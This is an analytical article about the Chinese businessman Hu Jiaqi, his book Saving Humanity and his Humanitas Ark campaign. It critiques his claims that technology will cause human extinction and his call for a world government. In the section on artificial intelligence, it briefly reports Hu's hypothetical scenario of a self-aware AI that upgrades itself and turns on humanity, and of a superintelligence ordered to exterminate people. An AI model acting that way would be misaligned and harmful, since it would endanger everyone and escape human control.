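# Hu Jiaqi and the Save Human Action Organization

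## Hu Jiaqi, his book and his organisation

Hu Jiaqi is a Chinese businessman and writer, born in Hunan province in 1962, who argues that continued advances in science and technology will drive humanity extinct. He expects this to happen within two or three centuries at most, and perhaps within one. He proposes merging all nations, in what he calls the Great Unification, to form a world government with the power to stop dangerous research permanently. He made this case in a long book, *Saving Humanity*, published in Chinese in 2007 and in English in 2018. Since 2018 he has also run an organisation to promote his ideas, first called the Save Human Action Organization (SHAO) and now called Humanitas Ark.

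Researchers call a danger of this kind an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Extinction is the clearest example. In Edouard Mathieu's interview *Existential Risks*, Simon Beard of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk explained the idea by saying that extinction would take away everything humanity might still have become.

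Most of what is in print about Hu comes from his own campaign, chiefly as press releases that it pays to distribute. News sites may carry these without editing or checking them, so the appearance of the campaign's text on Barchart (a financial data site) or Get News, for example, does not mean that a journalist looked into it.

### Career and company

The most reliable facts about Hu's life come from his company's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, because false statements in them can bring legal penalties. According to Julong Holding's *Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2025), the prospectus for its share offering, Hu earned a bachelor's degree in engineering in July 1983 from the Northeast Institute of Technology, now Northeastern University. He then spent ten years at the State Bureau of Building Materials Industry and its affiliated institutes and enterprises, where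 he rose to general manager and senior engineer. The bureau gave him a second prize for scientific and technical progress in 1988. From January 1994 he founded a series of companies in construction, technology and venture capital.

Julong, the company with public accounts, dates from 1997 and installs and maintains security, fire protection, parking and similar systems in large buildings. Its customers include an international airport in Beijing and more than 460 branches of a bank in southwest China. It is a small firm, with 42 full-time employees in September 2024 and revenue of about $24.7 million in the year to that month. Hu is its founder, chairman and chief executive, and the prospectus lists him as the holder of all the Class B shares, which carry twenty votes each. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 26 June 2025, according to DLA Piper (2025), the law firm that advised on the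 offering. Hu, aged 63, was still chairman and chief executive in *Form 20-F*, the annual report that Julong Holding (2026) filed the following February.

His biography in the two filings mentions neither the book nor the campaign. This proves little, since such documents describe business careers, but it means the filings cannot confirm his work on extinction. They also list no academic post, though the campaign regularly calls him a scholar. According to the prospectus, Hu owns 96% of Datongyi Holding, whose romanised Chinese name can be read as "great unification", a possible reference to his cause.

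Hu campaigns against technical progress, yet he is chief executive of Julong, a firm that promises investors "a relentless focus on technological innovations". The two roles conflict less than they seem to, because he wants the world to keep using existing technology that is safe and mature, which presumably includes Julong's car park barriers. The company's ten research staff and 22 patents are harder to reconcile with his views.

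In Get News' *A Pioneer in Research on the Holistic Survival of Humanity* (2025), the campaign describes the Nasdaq listing as a "byproduct" of a greater ideal and says that Hu puts corporate profits into the cause. The filings neither support nor refute this claim. Julong Holding reported no dividends to investors as of March 2025, so any money for the campaign up to then came from Hu's other firms or by some other route. The prospectus records a payment of RMB59.1 million in January 2024 to Beijing Huiju Tianxia Investment, another company that Hu founded, for Julong's operating business, but it does not record where the money went after that.

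Hu himself is the main source on his other career. According to a campaign release on Barchart, he entered the Northeast Institute at 17 and began his research on human survival the same year, 1979. "An intuitive feeling told me that science and technology could cause human extinction", he recalls in the release. It also lists him as a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference's district committee in Mentougou, Beijing. The conference is an advisory body to the Chinese state.

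### *Saving Humanity*

According to the campaign's account in Barchart's *This Is a True Story*, Hu enclosed a manuscript of *Saving Humanity* with his first open letter to world leaders in January 2007. The book came out in China later that year, and there is some evidence for this from outside the campaign. An archived copy of Wikipedia's *Saving Humanity* article cites a July 2007 Beijing Evening News item and an August 2007 notice from China Book International headed "'Saving Humanity' Finally Published".

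The campaign says the book is 800,000 words long. It is probably counting Chinese characters, as Chinese publishers do, but a full translation would still be several hundred thousand English words. The English edition has 444 pages, so it is very likely an abridgement.

FriesenPress published that edition in 2018. The company describes itself as a "publishing services provider" and refers to its writers as self-published authors. Such firms sell editing, design and distribution to the people whose books they produce, so the English edition is not evidence that an editor chose the book on its merits. In its blurb for *Saving Humanity*, FriesenPress calls Hu a "scholar and scientist" with almost forty years of research experience and describes the book as his first to appear in North America.

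Michael Kaler's review of *Saving Humanity* for Foreword Reviews is the fullest independent description of the book's contents. The book's thirteen chapters are nearly all the same length, and each has a short introduction followed by numbered sections and subsections. The first five cover threats other than artificial intelligence, from asteroids to nuclear war and climate change. Hu turns to AI and world government after about two hundred pages, and these topics fill the second half along with his plan for how nations might unite.

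One short chapter covers method. In a passage on a blog under Hu's name, apparently from the book, he asks how far ahead a study of humanity's future should look (Hu, 2018, *Section Three: The Far-Reaching Principle*). He calls a hundred years "much too short" and finds even four million years, roughly how long he thinks humans have existed, insufficient. He settles on a billion years or more. This choice affects everything he goes on to argue, because a danger too slight to notice over a century becomes close to certain over a billion years if it never goes away.

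Kaler gave the book three out of five and concluded that it was "imaginative if not grounded". He found it broad in scope, easy to read and highly organised, and thought the second half much livelier than the first. He complained that run-on sentences and wrong idioms were common in the translation, which called the superpowers "big countries" and genetic traits "information", and that the book had no index. He also objected that the opening chapters, though informative, had nothing to do with the book's thesis.

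The objection about structure holds if the thesis is, as Kaler takes it to be, that a self-aware AI will turn on humanity, because two hundred pages about asteroids and climate are then a detour. FriesenPress's blurb gives a wider thesis, that the chief threat is technology as such, rather than war, famine or climate change. According to its subtitle, the book ranks the world's threats, so it has to discuss those it places lower. The wider reading also matches Hu's letters, which concern science and technology in general.

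Kaler wrote the review for Clarion, a Foreword service that charges for reviews. According to a disclosure under the text, the publisher supplied free copies and paid a small fee, with no guarantee of a favourable review. The fee does not appear to have bought praise, since the review gave the book three out of five and listed grammatical faults. It is more useful than the tributes in the campaign's own material, which quotes unnamed scholars calling the book "an encyclopedia encompassing all human scientific knowledge".

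Two other titles recur in the releases, *On Human Extinction* and *The Greatest Problem*, usually without dates. In *Human Society Is Going Toward the Wrong Direction*, on the Sherbrooke Record's site, Hu tells a reader in Hong Kong to read the latter part of another volume, *Saving Humanity (Selected)*, after *On Human Extinction*. He puts the world's population at nearly 7.8 billion in the piece, which suggests that he wrote it around 2020.

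### From SHAO to Humanitas Ark

Hu founded SHAO eleven years after the Chinese edition of his book and within weeks of the English one. In *The 8th Open Letter to Leaders of Mankind* (2023), he wrote that he had founded it in 2018 "to promote the cause of saving humanity". The release on Barchart gives the founding date as December 2018 and says the organisation changed its name to Humanitas Ark in January 2025. Both dates come from the campaign itself, as does its claimed membership of many millions.

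### Was Hu the first?

The campaign also makes a large claim for Hu's place in the history of ideas. In *From Mythical Prophecy to Realism*, a release on Ohsem.me, it calls him "the world's earliest pioneer in systematically studying technological crises". It puts him ahead of the physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and "a full era" ahead of the Future of Humanity Institute, the research centre that Bostrom founded at Oxford. Two further releases attach numbers to the lead. In *A Systematic Exploration of Technological Risks*, on Barchart, Hu is three to ten years ahead of Hawking and six years ahead of the Oxford research. Get News' *A Comparison of the Research Outcomes of Hu Jiaqi and Nick Bostrom* shows where the six years come from: they separate Hu's book of 2007 from findings that Bostrom's team published in 2013. (The media contact for the first of these two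 is a polymer research institute in Dresden, and for the second a reconstruction fund in Azerbaijan. Neither release explains the connection.)

The published record does not support the claim. In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction*. He examined the dangers in turn, including biological warfare, nanotechnology and intelligent machines, and estimated the chance of extinction within five centuries at around 30%. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because their products could copy themselves. He proposed giving up certain lines of research altogether, which is close to what Hu later demanded.

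Bostrom's 2002 paper "Existential Risks" defined the term and sorted such risks into four classes. A year later Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century* and put the odds of civilisation surviving to 2100 at no better than even. These four works appeared four to eleven years before *Saving Humanity*.

Hu's six-year lead over Oxford depends on counting Oxford's work only from 2013. Bostrom's paper was already five years old when Hu published, and the Future of Humanity Institute had opened in 2005. The comparison with Hawking also leaves out an earlier warning. Hawking told the *Daily Telegraph* in 2001 that he feared an engineered virus might destroy the human race.

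The campaign's best defence is the word "systematically". In the Ohsem.me release, it acknowledges Bertrand Russell and the Club of Rome, the group behind the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*, as predecessors but calls their work "fragmented". That description might fit a magazine article like Joy's, but it doesn't fit Leslie's book-length survey, which has a philosophical argument running through it, or Bostrom's paper, which is largely devoted to classification. In a comparison on Get News, the campaign itself credits Bostrom with "systematizing" the concept of existential risk. The idea of human extinction is also far older than any of these works, and the historian Thomas Moynihan traces it back several centuries in *X-Risk*.

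The remaining claim is that Hu began in 1979, which would put him ahead of Leslie and everyone after him, but it rests on his word alone. The three releases that press the priority claim cite nothing he wrote before 2007, and the campaign is not careful with the chronology. Barchart's *The Story of One Million Letters* describes the 2007 manuscript as the fruit of "19 years of labor, begun in 1979", when the interval is 28. There is no particular reason to doubt that Hu had the idea as a 17-year-old engineering student, but scholars settle priority by what people publish. A narrower claim, that Hu was early among authors writing in Chinese, might well hold up, though the campaign does not make it.

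## The argument that technology will end humanity

Hu has argued for his forecast of extinction in more than one way. *Hu Jiaqi, the Famous Anthropologist Wrote to Human Leaders* (2019), a blog post about his fourth open letter, gives an early version in three points: science can produce something capable of killing everyone, people cannot accurately judge the safety of every technology beforehand, and they will not all use every technology well. Hu accepts that people can judge some technologies correctly, but his argument requires only that they misjudge a single lethal one.

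By 2026 the campaign had a more formal version of this argument. *Stepping Out of the Probability Fog*, a press release, derives human extinction from five "axioms", or assumptions taken as given.

### Five axioms and five steps

The axioms are that human nature is constant, that technology's destructive power only rises, that competition between groups cannot be reversed, that defence always lags behind attack, and that technology is uncertain. The release mostly just lists them, so the reasoning has to come from Hu's other writings.

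*The Core of Hu Jiaqi's Academic Thought* (Get News, 2026) sets out the campaign's position that society can guide people's behaviour but cannot fundamentally change human nature. In *Imbalanced Evolution May Lead to Human Extinction*, Hu (2008) traced the problem to uneven evolution. He divided human intelligence into creativity, the ability to understand and change nature, and the rationality that ought to control it. Creativity has leapt forward three times at shrinking intervals: several million years for tools and fire, ten thousand for farming, and little more than two hundred for industry. He thinks rationality has hardly advanced, since people still slaughter each other as they did two thousand years ago, now with better weapons.

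Hu argues that competition stops any one country from holding back. In his twelfth open letter, dated December 2025 and published in full by HackerNoon, he writes that if one country bans high-risk AI research, others accelerate theirs. He calls this a "prisoner's dilemma", a situation in which each party gains by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all stopped.

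Hu uses "uncertainty" to mean that harm can come from things that looked safe. His standard examples are Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer, and the pesticide DDT, which harmed birds' eggs. In *Hu Jiaqi, the Founder of SHAO, Replied Nobel Prize Winner*, a release about his correspondence with the chemist Jacques Dubochet, he adds that good intentions do not guarantee safety either. He says morals and laws restrain society as a whole, but anyone may do something terrible at any time.

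The deduction then runs as follows:

1. Technological development makes tools more destructive.
2. Since the Industrial Revolution, their power has been rapidly approaching the level needed to cause extinction.
3. If development continues without control, it will reach that level.
4. Nobody can defend against means of that kind.
5. Sooner or later somebody will unleash them, on purpose or by accident.

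The campaign concludes that extinction "will inevitably occur unless the current development model is changed". Hu predicts extinction only if nations go on developing technology as they do now.

By calling its premises axioms, the campaign avoids having to defend them, and they need defending. Hu (2018) presented much the same ideas as four "uncertainties" in *SECTION THREE*, a part of the book about the dangers humanity creates for itself: how destructive technology can ultimately become, whether people can use it rationally, whether they can judge it accurately, and whether they can control its development. He was gloomy about the answers, but he treated these as questions. He also wrote that if people recognised the danger and acted rationally to curb it, technology could not threaten humanity's survival, however destructive it became.

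Whether destructive power "only rises" depends on what is being measured. Hu (2018) himself reports in *SECTION FIVE* that the five main nuclear powers had 70,000 warheads in 1986, that about 15,000 remain in the world, and that the largest bomb ever tested went off in 1961. Knowledge of how to build such weapons has not been lost, but the stockpile has fallen by nearly four-fifths.

Taken literally, the axiom about competition rules out Hu's own remedy, because nations could never merge if rivalry between groups were irreversible. He presumably means that nobody can reverse it while separate states exist.

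### The method, worked through for nanorobots

Hu calls his method "Extinction Path Analysis + Defense Limit Testing". He first traces how a technology could kill everyone, then considers whether any defence could reliably block that path. The 2026 releases on the method contain no worked example, but an article he published in a Hong Kong magazine in 2008 applies the same two stages to nanorobots. These hypothetical machines, the size of molecules, would move individual atoms.

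Hu (2008), in *The World is Crazy*, begins with the uses of nanorobots, from clearing cholesterol out of blood vessels to turning rubbish into goods. A single robot would be nearly useless, since even after moving hundreds of millions of atoms it would have finished an area smaller than a needle's tip. Its designers would therefore instruct it to build copies of itself as well as do its job. One robot makes ten, ten make a hundred, and so on. If the copying never stopped, the robots would use everything around them as raw material, including human bodies and eventually the planet. The Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, so at ten copies a round this would take fifty rounds at most, ignoring any limits on energy and usable materials.

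Hu then considers two defences that scientists had suggested. Designers could program the robots to destroy themselves after several generations, or make them able to copy themselves only from one material, such as rubbish. He argues that these defences could fail if a program error kept the copying going, the designers forgot to include the controls, or a malicious scientist left them out. He concludes that if any of these happens once, humanity and the Earth are "bound to be ruined".

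The path is a recognised worry, and Hu cites Bill Joy in support of it. The defence test is less convincing. Hu shows that each safeguard might fail, which is true of any safeguard, and then treats failure as certain. He also considers only defences inside the robots' own programming. Eric Drexler, the engineer who made runaway replicators famous in the 1980s, argued with Chris Phoenix in 2004 that nanoscale factories would not need free-roaming, self-copying machines, and that the world should ban building such machines. A ban might not stop a malicious scientist, however, and this is the hardest part of Hu's case to answer.

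Nuclear weapons do not meet Hu's standard for an extinction threat. He argues in the book that existing arsenals could not kill everyone, partly because the damage would be local and people "will have many ways to avoid the attacks", which implies that defence sometimes works.

Hu's list of lethal technologies also includes "future technology", after nanotechnology, bioengineering and artificial intelligence. In his eighth letter, from 2023, he argued that if the first three cannot exterminate humanity, something more powerful will inevitably emerge. Nobody can apply the method to this last entry, because nobody can trace a path for an invention that no one has yet conceived, or test defences against it. The method can show at best that certain known technologies are dangerous, so the certainty that technology will end humanity has to come from the axioms.

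### How soon

Hu's timescales for extinction vary. In the first letter, in 2007, he wrote that it was two to three centuries away at most and perhaps less than one. In the sixth, in 2021, he again wrote of two or three hundred years "from now", without subtracting the fourteen years that had passed, and added that it might come in this century. In the eighth he warned that many technologies could wipe out humanity "over the next several decades". In the twelfth he gave a timescale of a century for AI weapons.

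The figures are compatible if the shorter ones refer to when the means will exist and the longer ones to when someone will use them, but Hu does not draw that distinction. The sixth, eighth and twelfth letters contain no calculations to support the figures. The 2008 article includes a more precise forecast, from an unnamed source, that nanorobot research would succeed within twenty years, or by 2028.

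### Where artificial intelligence comes in

AI is third in the fourth letter's list of threats, and the twelfth letter is almost entirely about it. In Hu's older argument, set out in *Hu Jiaqi-the Famous Anthropologist's Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an intelligent robot could learn, not merely store, all the world's knowledge in a short time. It would use that knowledge to upgrade itself until it was thousands or even hundreds of millions of times more intelligent than people. At some point in this learning it would become self-aware, and it would then treat humans as humans treat lower species. Companies and governments might write rules for coexistence, but Hu objects that "the rules have always been formulated by the strong".

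Hu does not explain how learning would lead to self-awareness. He says only that it will come "sooner or later". He expects the robots to feel contempt for humans, by analogy with how people treat animals. In 2008 he used the same analogy to argue that visiting aliens would probably kill us or eat us. The danger does not depend on self-awareness or contempt. Many researchers who fear AI worry that a very capable system would pursue badly chosen goals, whether or not it was self-aware. Hu also describes a scenario that does not require self-awareness, in which a scientist orders a superintelligent robot to exterminate humanity and to replicate on a massive scale.

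Hu also omits analysis that his own method requires when he discusses AI. He explains why robots might want to get rid of people but says little about how they would kill more than eight billion of them. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* examines that question and concludes that killing everyone "wouldn't be that easy".

Hu says in the twelfth letter that in 2015 he called for guarding against AI self-awareness, but he does not say where. The call was not in one of the open letters, because the third dates from 2013 and the fourth, according to the campaign release *52 to 1000000*, from early 2019. The subject was already public by 2015. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) reported that in January of that year AI experts, including co-founders of the laboratory DeepMind, signed a pledge to keep progress in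 the field within human control.

The twelfth letter is about generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek that produce text and other material on request. Hu sees the threat as coming more from the states and companies that use machines than from machines that rebel. He warns that autonomous weapons and maliciously used generative AI could become "invisible blades" that destroy humanity. He supports this with several factual claims but cites no sources for them.

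Hu's most specific claim is that over 20 countries are "secretly advancing" research on AI weapons. Some governments, including those of the United States and Britain, publish strategies for military AI, so the general point is sound, but nobody can check a count of secret programmes without knowing who made it. Hu also writes that "research shows" advanced models can work out principles of military technology independently and generate misleading information to manipulate public opinion, but he names no study. The claim about misleading information is plausible. The one about military technology is too vague to test, since it could cover anything from school-level ballistics upwards.

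Some of the letter's numbers look like rhetoric. Hu says that generative AI handles "millions of interactions per second", but even one million a second would be 86 billion a day, or more than ten for every person alive. He also says that it spreads hundreds of times faster than nuclear weapons did and is a thousand times easier to conceal, but he does not explain how anyone would measure either.

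### From "could" to "will certainly"

In the twelfth letter, Hu writes that AI "could" destroy humanity, whereas the campaign's thesis is that technology "will inevitably" do so. The usual argument for the stronger claim is that a small risk becomes a large one if people take it often enough. Hu made this argument about physics experiments in 2008, writing that if each had a 1% chance of releasing a force able to destroy the world, a hundred of them would bring the chance to 100%.

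The correct figure is about 63%, because the chance of surviving all hundred experiments is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or roughly 37%. The chance of disaster reaches 95% after about 300 such experiments, and it never reaches 100%. Hu is right, however, that the total risk rises with each experiment, and the same reasoning applies to each passing year.

If technology carried a constant 0.1% risk of extinction each year, a figure invented for illustration, the total risk would be about 26% over 300 years and 95% over 3,000. But Hu forecasts extinction within two or three centuries, and for the risk to reach 95% in 300 years, the yearly risk would have to be ten times higher, at about 1%.

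If the risk starts at the same 0.1% but shrinks by 1% of its value each year, as people learn to manage it, the yearly risks add up to only 10%, so the total chance of extinction never passes about 10%. A risk that fell much more slowly could still make extinction nearly certain. Hu must therefore also assume that people cannot reduce the risk fast enough.

### Can people bring the risk down?

His evidence is partly historical. In the 2008 article, he argues that whenever scientists have had to choose between an experiment and the safety of the world, they have chosen the experiment. He cites the first atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb, a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000 and the Large Hadron Collider, which had just started up near Geneva. He writes that before the first atomic test, people feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and that no one could predict what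 would happen.

The atomic bomb's designers tried to judge its danger before using it. Tallinn (2015), in *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions*, describes LA-602, a Manhattan Project report on whether a nuclear explosion could burn up the atmosphere, as probably the first piece of existential risk research. He places it six months before the first test. The report is dated August 1946, a year after the test, but project scientists had been doing such calculations since 1942. They concluded, correctly, that the atmosphere would not ignite. Hu can fairly reply that they risked the world on their own calculations, and the report did end by recommending further work. Even so, the episode counts against the idea that people cannot judge a new technology before they use it.

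The claim that defence always lags is better supported. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) gives a structural reason from computer security, where an attacker needs only one working route and defenders have to consider every route. Nuclear missiles are a good historical example. The Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, and nearly seventy years later no country can reliably stop a large attack. Governments have relied on the threat of retaliation instead.

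Freon is a good case against the claim, although Hu cites it in support. In 2008 he wrote that the holes in the ozone layer would be hard to repair within a hundred years. Chemists had warned about this family of gases in 1974, and British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985. Governments began to phase the gases out two years later under the Montreal Protocol. According to a UN-backed assessment released in 2023, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. The defence came more than a decade after the chemists' warning, but it caught up, and rival states achieved it without a world government.

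The ozone layer was a comparatively easy problem because the damage built up slowly, industry found substitutes, and nobody wanted the harm for its own sake. An engineered plague or a hostile AI might leave no time for repair. That is a serious reason to worry about particular technologies, but it does not show that defence always fails, which the five steps require.

### The dispute over probabilities

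Hu would reject this sort of arithmetic. *Stepping Out of the Probability Fog*, a campaign release, reports his view that probability estimates of extinction are "unscientific, meaningless, and very harmful". Human extinction has never happened, so researchers have no past cases on which to base an estimate. Their published figures range from 0 to 100%, which he takes as a sign that they mostly reflect the researchers' own assumptions. He also objects that any figure below 100% gives people false hope. Hmedium's *Hu Jiaqi Meets Nobel Economics Laureate Professor Eric Maskin* (2026), another campaign release, reports him saying that such methods foster a "gambler's mentality" and lead people to neglect the threat.

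He is right that informed opinion varies widely. Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, cites a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. By contrast, Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026) reports that Ng, a prominent AI researcher, dismisses the warnings as science fiction and a publicity wave meant to shape regulation. But the lack of data counts against Hu's figure of 100% as much as it does against an estimate of 10%.

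The campaign also argues from probability that any chance of extinction, "no matter how small, multiplied by infinity, still equals infinity". Taken literally, this makes every policy equally bad, because every policy, including a world government, carries some chance of extinction. To prefer his remedy, Hu has to believe that it makes extinction less likely, which requires comparing likelihoods even if he doesn't put numbers on them.

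Certainty of disaster may affect people worse than the "gambler's mentality" does. *A Detailed Critique of One Section* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker on a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the world's future looked grim and that people should therefore focus on looking after themselves. Hu could answer that his forecast is conditional and so gives people good reason to act, but it is unclear whether readers notice the condition when he uses the word "inevitably".

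Hu made a large concession at a meeting in March 2026, described in *Hu Jiaqi, Chairman of Humanitas Ark, in Dialogue with Nobel Laureate*. He said that the thesis "cannot be falsified", meaning that no observation could prove it wrong, although the risk "can be partially validated and assessed". He conceded more than he needed to, because a forecast with a deadline can be tested. If nations keep developing technology without restraint and people are still alive in 2307, the forecast of 2007 will have failed. But no one can wait that long before choosing a policy, and assessing the risk in the meantime means estimating its size, which again involves probability.

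In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, publicly backed a warning that AI might kill everyone, Huxiu reported. The warning came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. "AISN #81" (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reported Hubinger's personal estimate of the risk as above 10% within a decade, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

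Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk over a single decade is arguably more alarming for the near term than Hu's first letter, in which Hu gave humanity up to three centuries. If that risk recurred every decade, the total over 300 years would be about 96%, close to what Hu predicts, but Hubinger made no such projection. He can revise his estimate as evidence comes in about how well safety work is going, while Hu's stays at 100% until nations agree to halt technology.

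## The remedy: a world government and a halt to technology

On Get News, the campaign lists the steps of Hu's plan for such a halt in a fixed order: public awakening, human unification, restriction of technology, social reconstruction and, as the result, lasting survival. People first have to grasp the danger, which clears the way for the Great Unification. The new world government then restricts technology and rebuilds society so that people no longer chase technical gains.

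### Why unification comes first

Hu puts world unification before a ban on technology because he thinks no country can risk halting development alone. On Barchart, the campaign attributes this to the fear of "falling behind and being beaten", a stock phrase in Chinese politics.

The table shows how this prisoner's dilemma works. Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to halt or continue a dangerous line of research. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Each pair lists A's result first, and higher numbers are better.

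| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B halts, A gets 3 by halting too but 4 by continuing, because it gains a lead. If B continues, A gets 1 by halting and 2 by keeping up. A therefore does better by continuing in either case, and so does B. Both continue and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had halted.

A world government could break the deadlock by punishing whoever continues. Suppose the penalty is 2 points. Continuing then yields 2 points instead of 4 against a rival that halts, and 0 instead of 2 against one that doesn't, so halting is better in both cases. Any penalty above 1 point would have the same effect.

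This is the best part of Hu's case, but it depends on the penalty, which would work just as well if a treaty body with inspectors and sanctions imposed it. To justify a single world government, Hu has to show that nothing else could enforce the penalty.

The numbers in the table also depend on leaders discounting the danger. If A's leaders believed that research in either country would kill everyone, the 4 for racing ahead would become one of the worst numbers in the table, and A would halt as long as it trusted B to do so. Hu's first step, public awakening, is meant to create this belief. But if it worked that well, governments might manage to agree on a halt without a world government, and they would hardly agree to abolish themselves if it failed. Hu's best reply is probably that conviction fades and a single doubting government is enough to restart the race, whereas an institution can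 remain after the conviction that created it has faded.

### What the government would restrict

Under the Humanitas Ark charter, as the campaign summarises it on Barchart, the world would evaluate research strictly, permanently shelving and "even forgetting" any technology that could threaten humanity as a whole, along with the theories behind it. Safe and mature technologies would spread to every country, which Hu thinks would give everyone enough food and clothing.

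He went further in his reply to the chemist Jacques Dubochet, which the campaign reports in DP Tribune's *Footsteps Will Finally Reach the Dream Place*, writing that science and technology must not develop "to a higher level" at all. A general ceiling is much harsher than case-by-case review, but it fits his argument better. He maintains that people can't reliably judge a technology's safety beforehand, and that would include the people on a review board.

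The same doubt applies to the technologies he would keep. Freon had been on the market for about four decades when chemists warned in 1974 that it could damage the ozone layer. A government looking for safe and mature products in 1970 would have spread it around the world.

Sealing away theories is harder still, because dangerous and useful technologies often share them. Nuclear physics underlies both bombs and radiotherapy, and the genetics that could be used to engineer a plague is also used to make vaccines. Officials who had forgotten a dangerous idea would also not recognise it when somebody rediscovered it.

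### The stopping point

In March 2026, Hu said technology should ideally have stopped about fifty years after the Industrial Revolution, according to *Hu Jiaqi, Chairman of Humanitas Ark, in Dialogue with Nobel Laureate*. He argued that people could by then have "easily" met their basic needs while remaining at a safe distance from technologies capable of causing extinction.

The campaign dates the Industrial Revolution to the mid-18th century, so the stopping point falls around 1800. Hu is right that nobody in 1800 could have killed everyone, but the first half of his claim is wrong. Thomas Malthus published his essay on why population tends to outgrow the food supply in 1798, and famine remained common in Europe and Asia for decades afterwards. More than two in five children born around 1800 died before age five, compared with fewer than one in twenty today.

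Hu's own population figures show the difficulty. In his reply to a reader on the Sherbrooke Record's site, he gives 0.7 billion people for the mid-18th century and nearly 7.8 billion for recent years, an elevenfold rise. Farmers could not feed 7.8 billion people with the methods of 1800. Factories began making nitrogen fertiliser from air only in the 1910s, and by common estimates it now supports close to half the world's population. Doctors in 1800 had Edward Jenner's new smallpox vaccine but no anaesthesia, germ theory, insulin or antibiotics.

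If Hu meant fifty years after the Industrial Revolution ended, which historians often place around 1840, the stopping point moves later, to about 1890. A halt then would have allowed anaesthesia and germ theory, but still not antibiotics or synthetic fertiliser.

Hu probably meant that humanity should have stopped developing technology in 1800 and should stop now, not that it should go back to 1800. The release describes what people of that time "would have been able" to do, and it recommends spreading existing technology, which today includes fertiliser and penicillin. On this reading, the plan avoids the mass starvation that a return to 1800 would cause, but Hu is still recommending a level of technology more than two centuries past his own safety margin without explaining why it is safe enough.

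If humanity had stopped developing technology at Hu's ideal point, it would also have lacked the means that he says make a world government possible. He considers the Great Unification feasible because modern transport and communications have turned the world into a "global village". In 1800 a letter from London to Beijing took months.

By Hu's own reckoning, spreading today's technology would also strain the Earth. He tells readers of the Sherbrooke Record that there are now eleven times as many people, each producing sixty times as much, and that together they place 600 to 700 times the old burden on the planet. Bringing the poorer half of the world up to modern standards would add to that burden.

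### Three principles and an ideal society

Hu wants the new order to follow three principles. He sets out two of them in detail in another passage on the blog.

Hu's principle of maximum value ranks survival first and happiness second. When equal numbers of people are affected, survival takes priority, so ten people may have to give up some happiness to save ten lives (Hu 2018, *Section Two*). Between goods of the same kind, the good of the larger number takes priority. Hu allows some flexibility, because a strict ranking would require scrapping every car and aeroplane. These kill people, but the threat to humanity is tiny and the benefit large. He allows no such flexibility when the whole species is at risk, in which case "all other values can be sacrificed".

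Hu uses "all humans" to mean people of every generation, and he wants to plan for a billion years or more. People alive today are therefore a tiny minority. Applied literally, the rule that the larger number wins would let a government demand almost anything of them for the sake of future generations.

The principle of justice might restrain it, but not when restraint would matter most, because Hu adds "overall justice", under which smaller interests serve larger ones. He defines justice as fairness combined with reason, meaning that institutions must also suit human nature and circumstances. He wants equal rights for individuals, groups and generations, including every citizen's right to vote and stand for office. The third principle, far-sightedness, forbids any generation to sacrifice the survival of later ones for its own gain.

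Hu hopes to build a society that is "peaceful, friendly, equitably prosperous, and non-competitive". Peace would come from ending rivalry between states, and friendliness from education and the gradual integration of peoples and religions. Money now spent on armies and trade barriers would pay for general prosperity. World military spending in 2023 was $2.4 trillion, or about $300 for every person alive, according to *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper from a Swedish research institute (Jebari and Adler, 2025).

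Hu cares about equality partly because he believes happiness comes from comparing one's life with one's own past and with other people's lives. In his view, large gaps in wealth make most people unhappy, however much they own. This theory weakens his case for halting technology, because people in a society that has stopped advancing have less reason to feel better off than they used to be.

The absence of competition is harder to reconcile with Hu's other views. He holds that human nature, including greed, cannot fundamentally change. He also argues that when a state pursues fairness and ignores reason, people lose the will to produce and everyone becomes poor, and he gives Mao-era China and present-day North Korea as examples. Yet the campaign's outline of the ideal society offers only collaboration and "spiritual fulfillment" in place of competition.

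### The twelfth letter's proposals

Hu made more modest proposals in his twelfth open letter, published on HackerNoon. He called on governments to begin negotiating a UN convention on generative AI that would prohibit weapons that make their own decisions and the use of AI to manipulate public opinion on a large scale. He also proposed that the UN set up a global testing centre to certify the safety of AI products from every country, and that leaders build a consensus for the Great Unification more quickly.

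The first proposal resembles existing diplomatic efforts. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. A testing centre could help regulate commercial products, because a company could no longer escape one country's rules by moving to another. But it would do little about the secret weapons programmes Hu warns of in the same letter, since governments would not submit those for certification.

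Hu describes these two measures as urgent but "only temporary". He doesn't explain why in the letter, but he gives one reason in his reply to Dubochet. Dubochet had suggested that the UN supervise all technologies, and Hu answered that the UN only coordinates countries and cannot control them. A convention would leave the states in the payoff table as rivals, free to cheat or withdraw. It would also cover only one technology, while Hu expects others to be just as lethal.

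In Get News' *The Three Proposals by Hu Jiaqi*, the campaign describes a stronger UN regulator, with real-time monitoring and penalties for countries that break the rules. If states would accept such a body, much of the argument for abolishing states would no longer apply. The campaign also says that building consensus "does not entail the immediate establishment of a world government" and admits that national interests are an obstacle.

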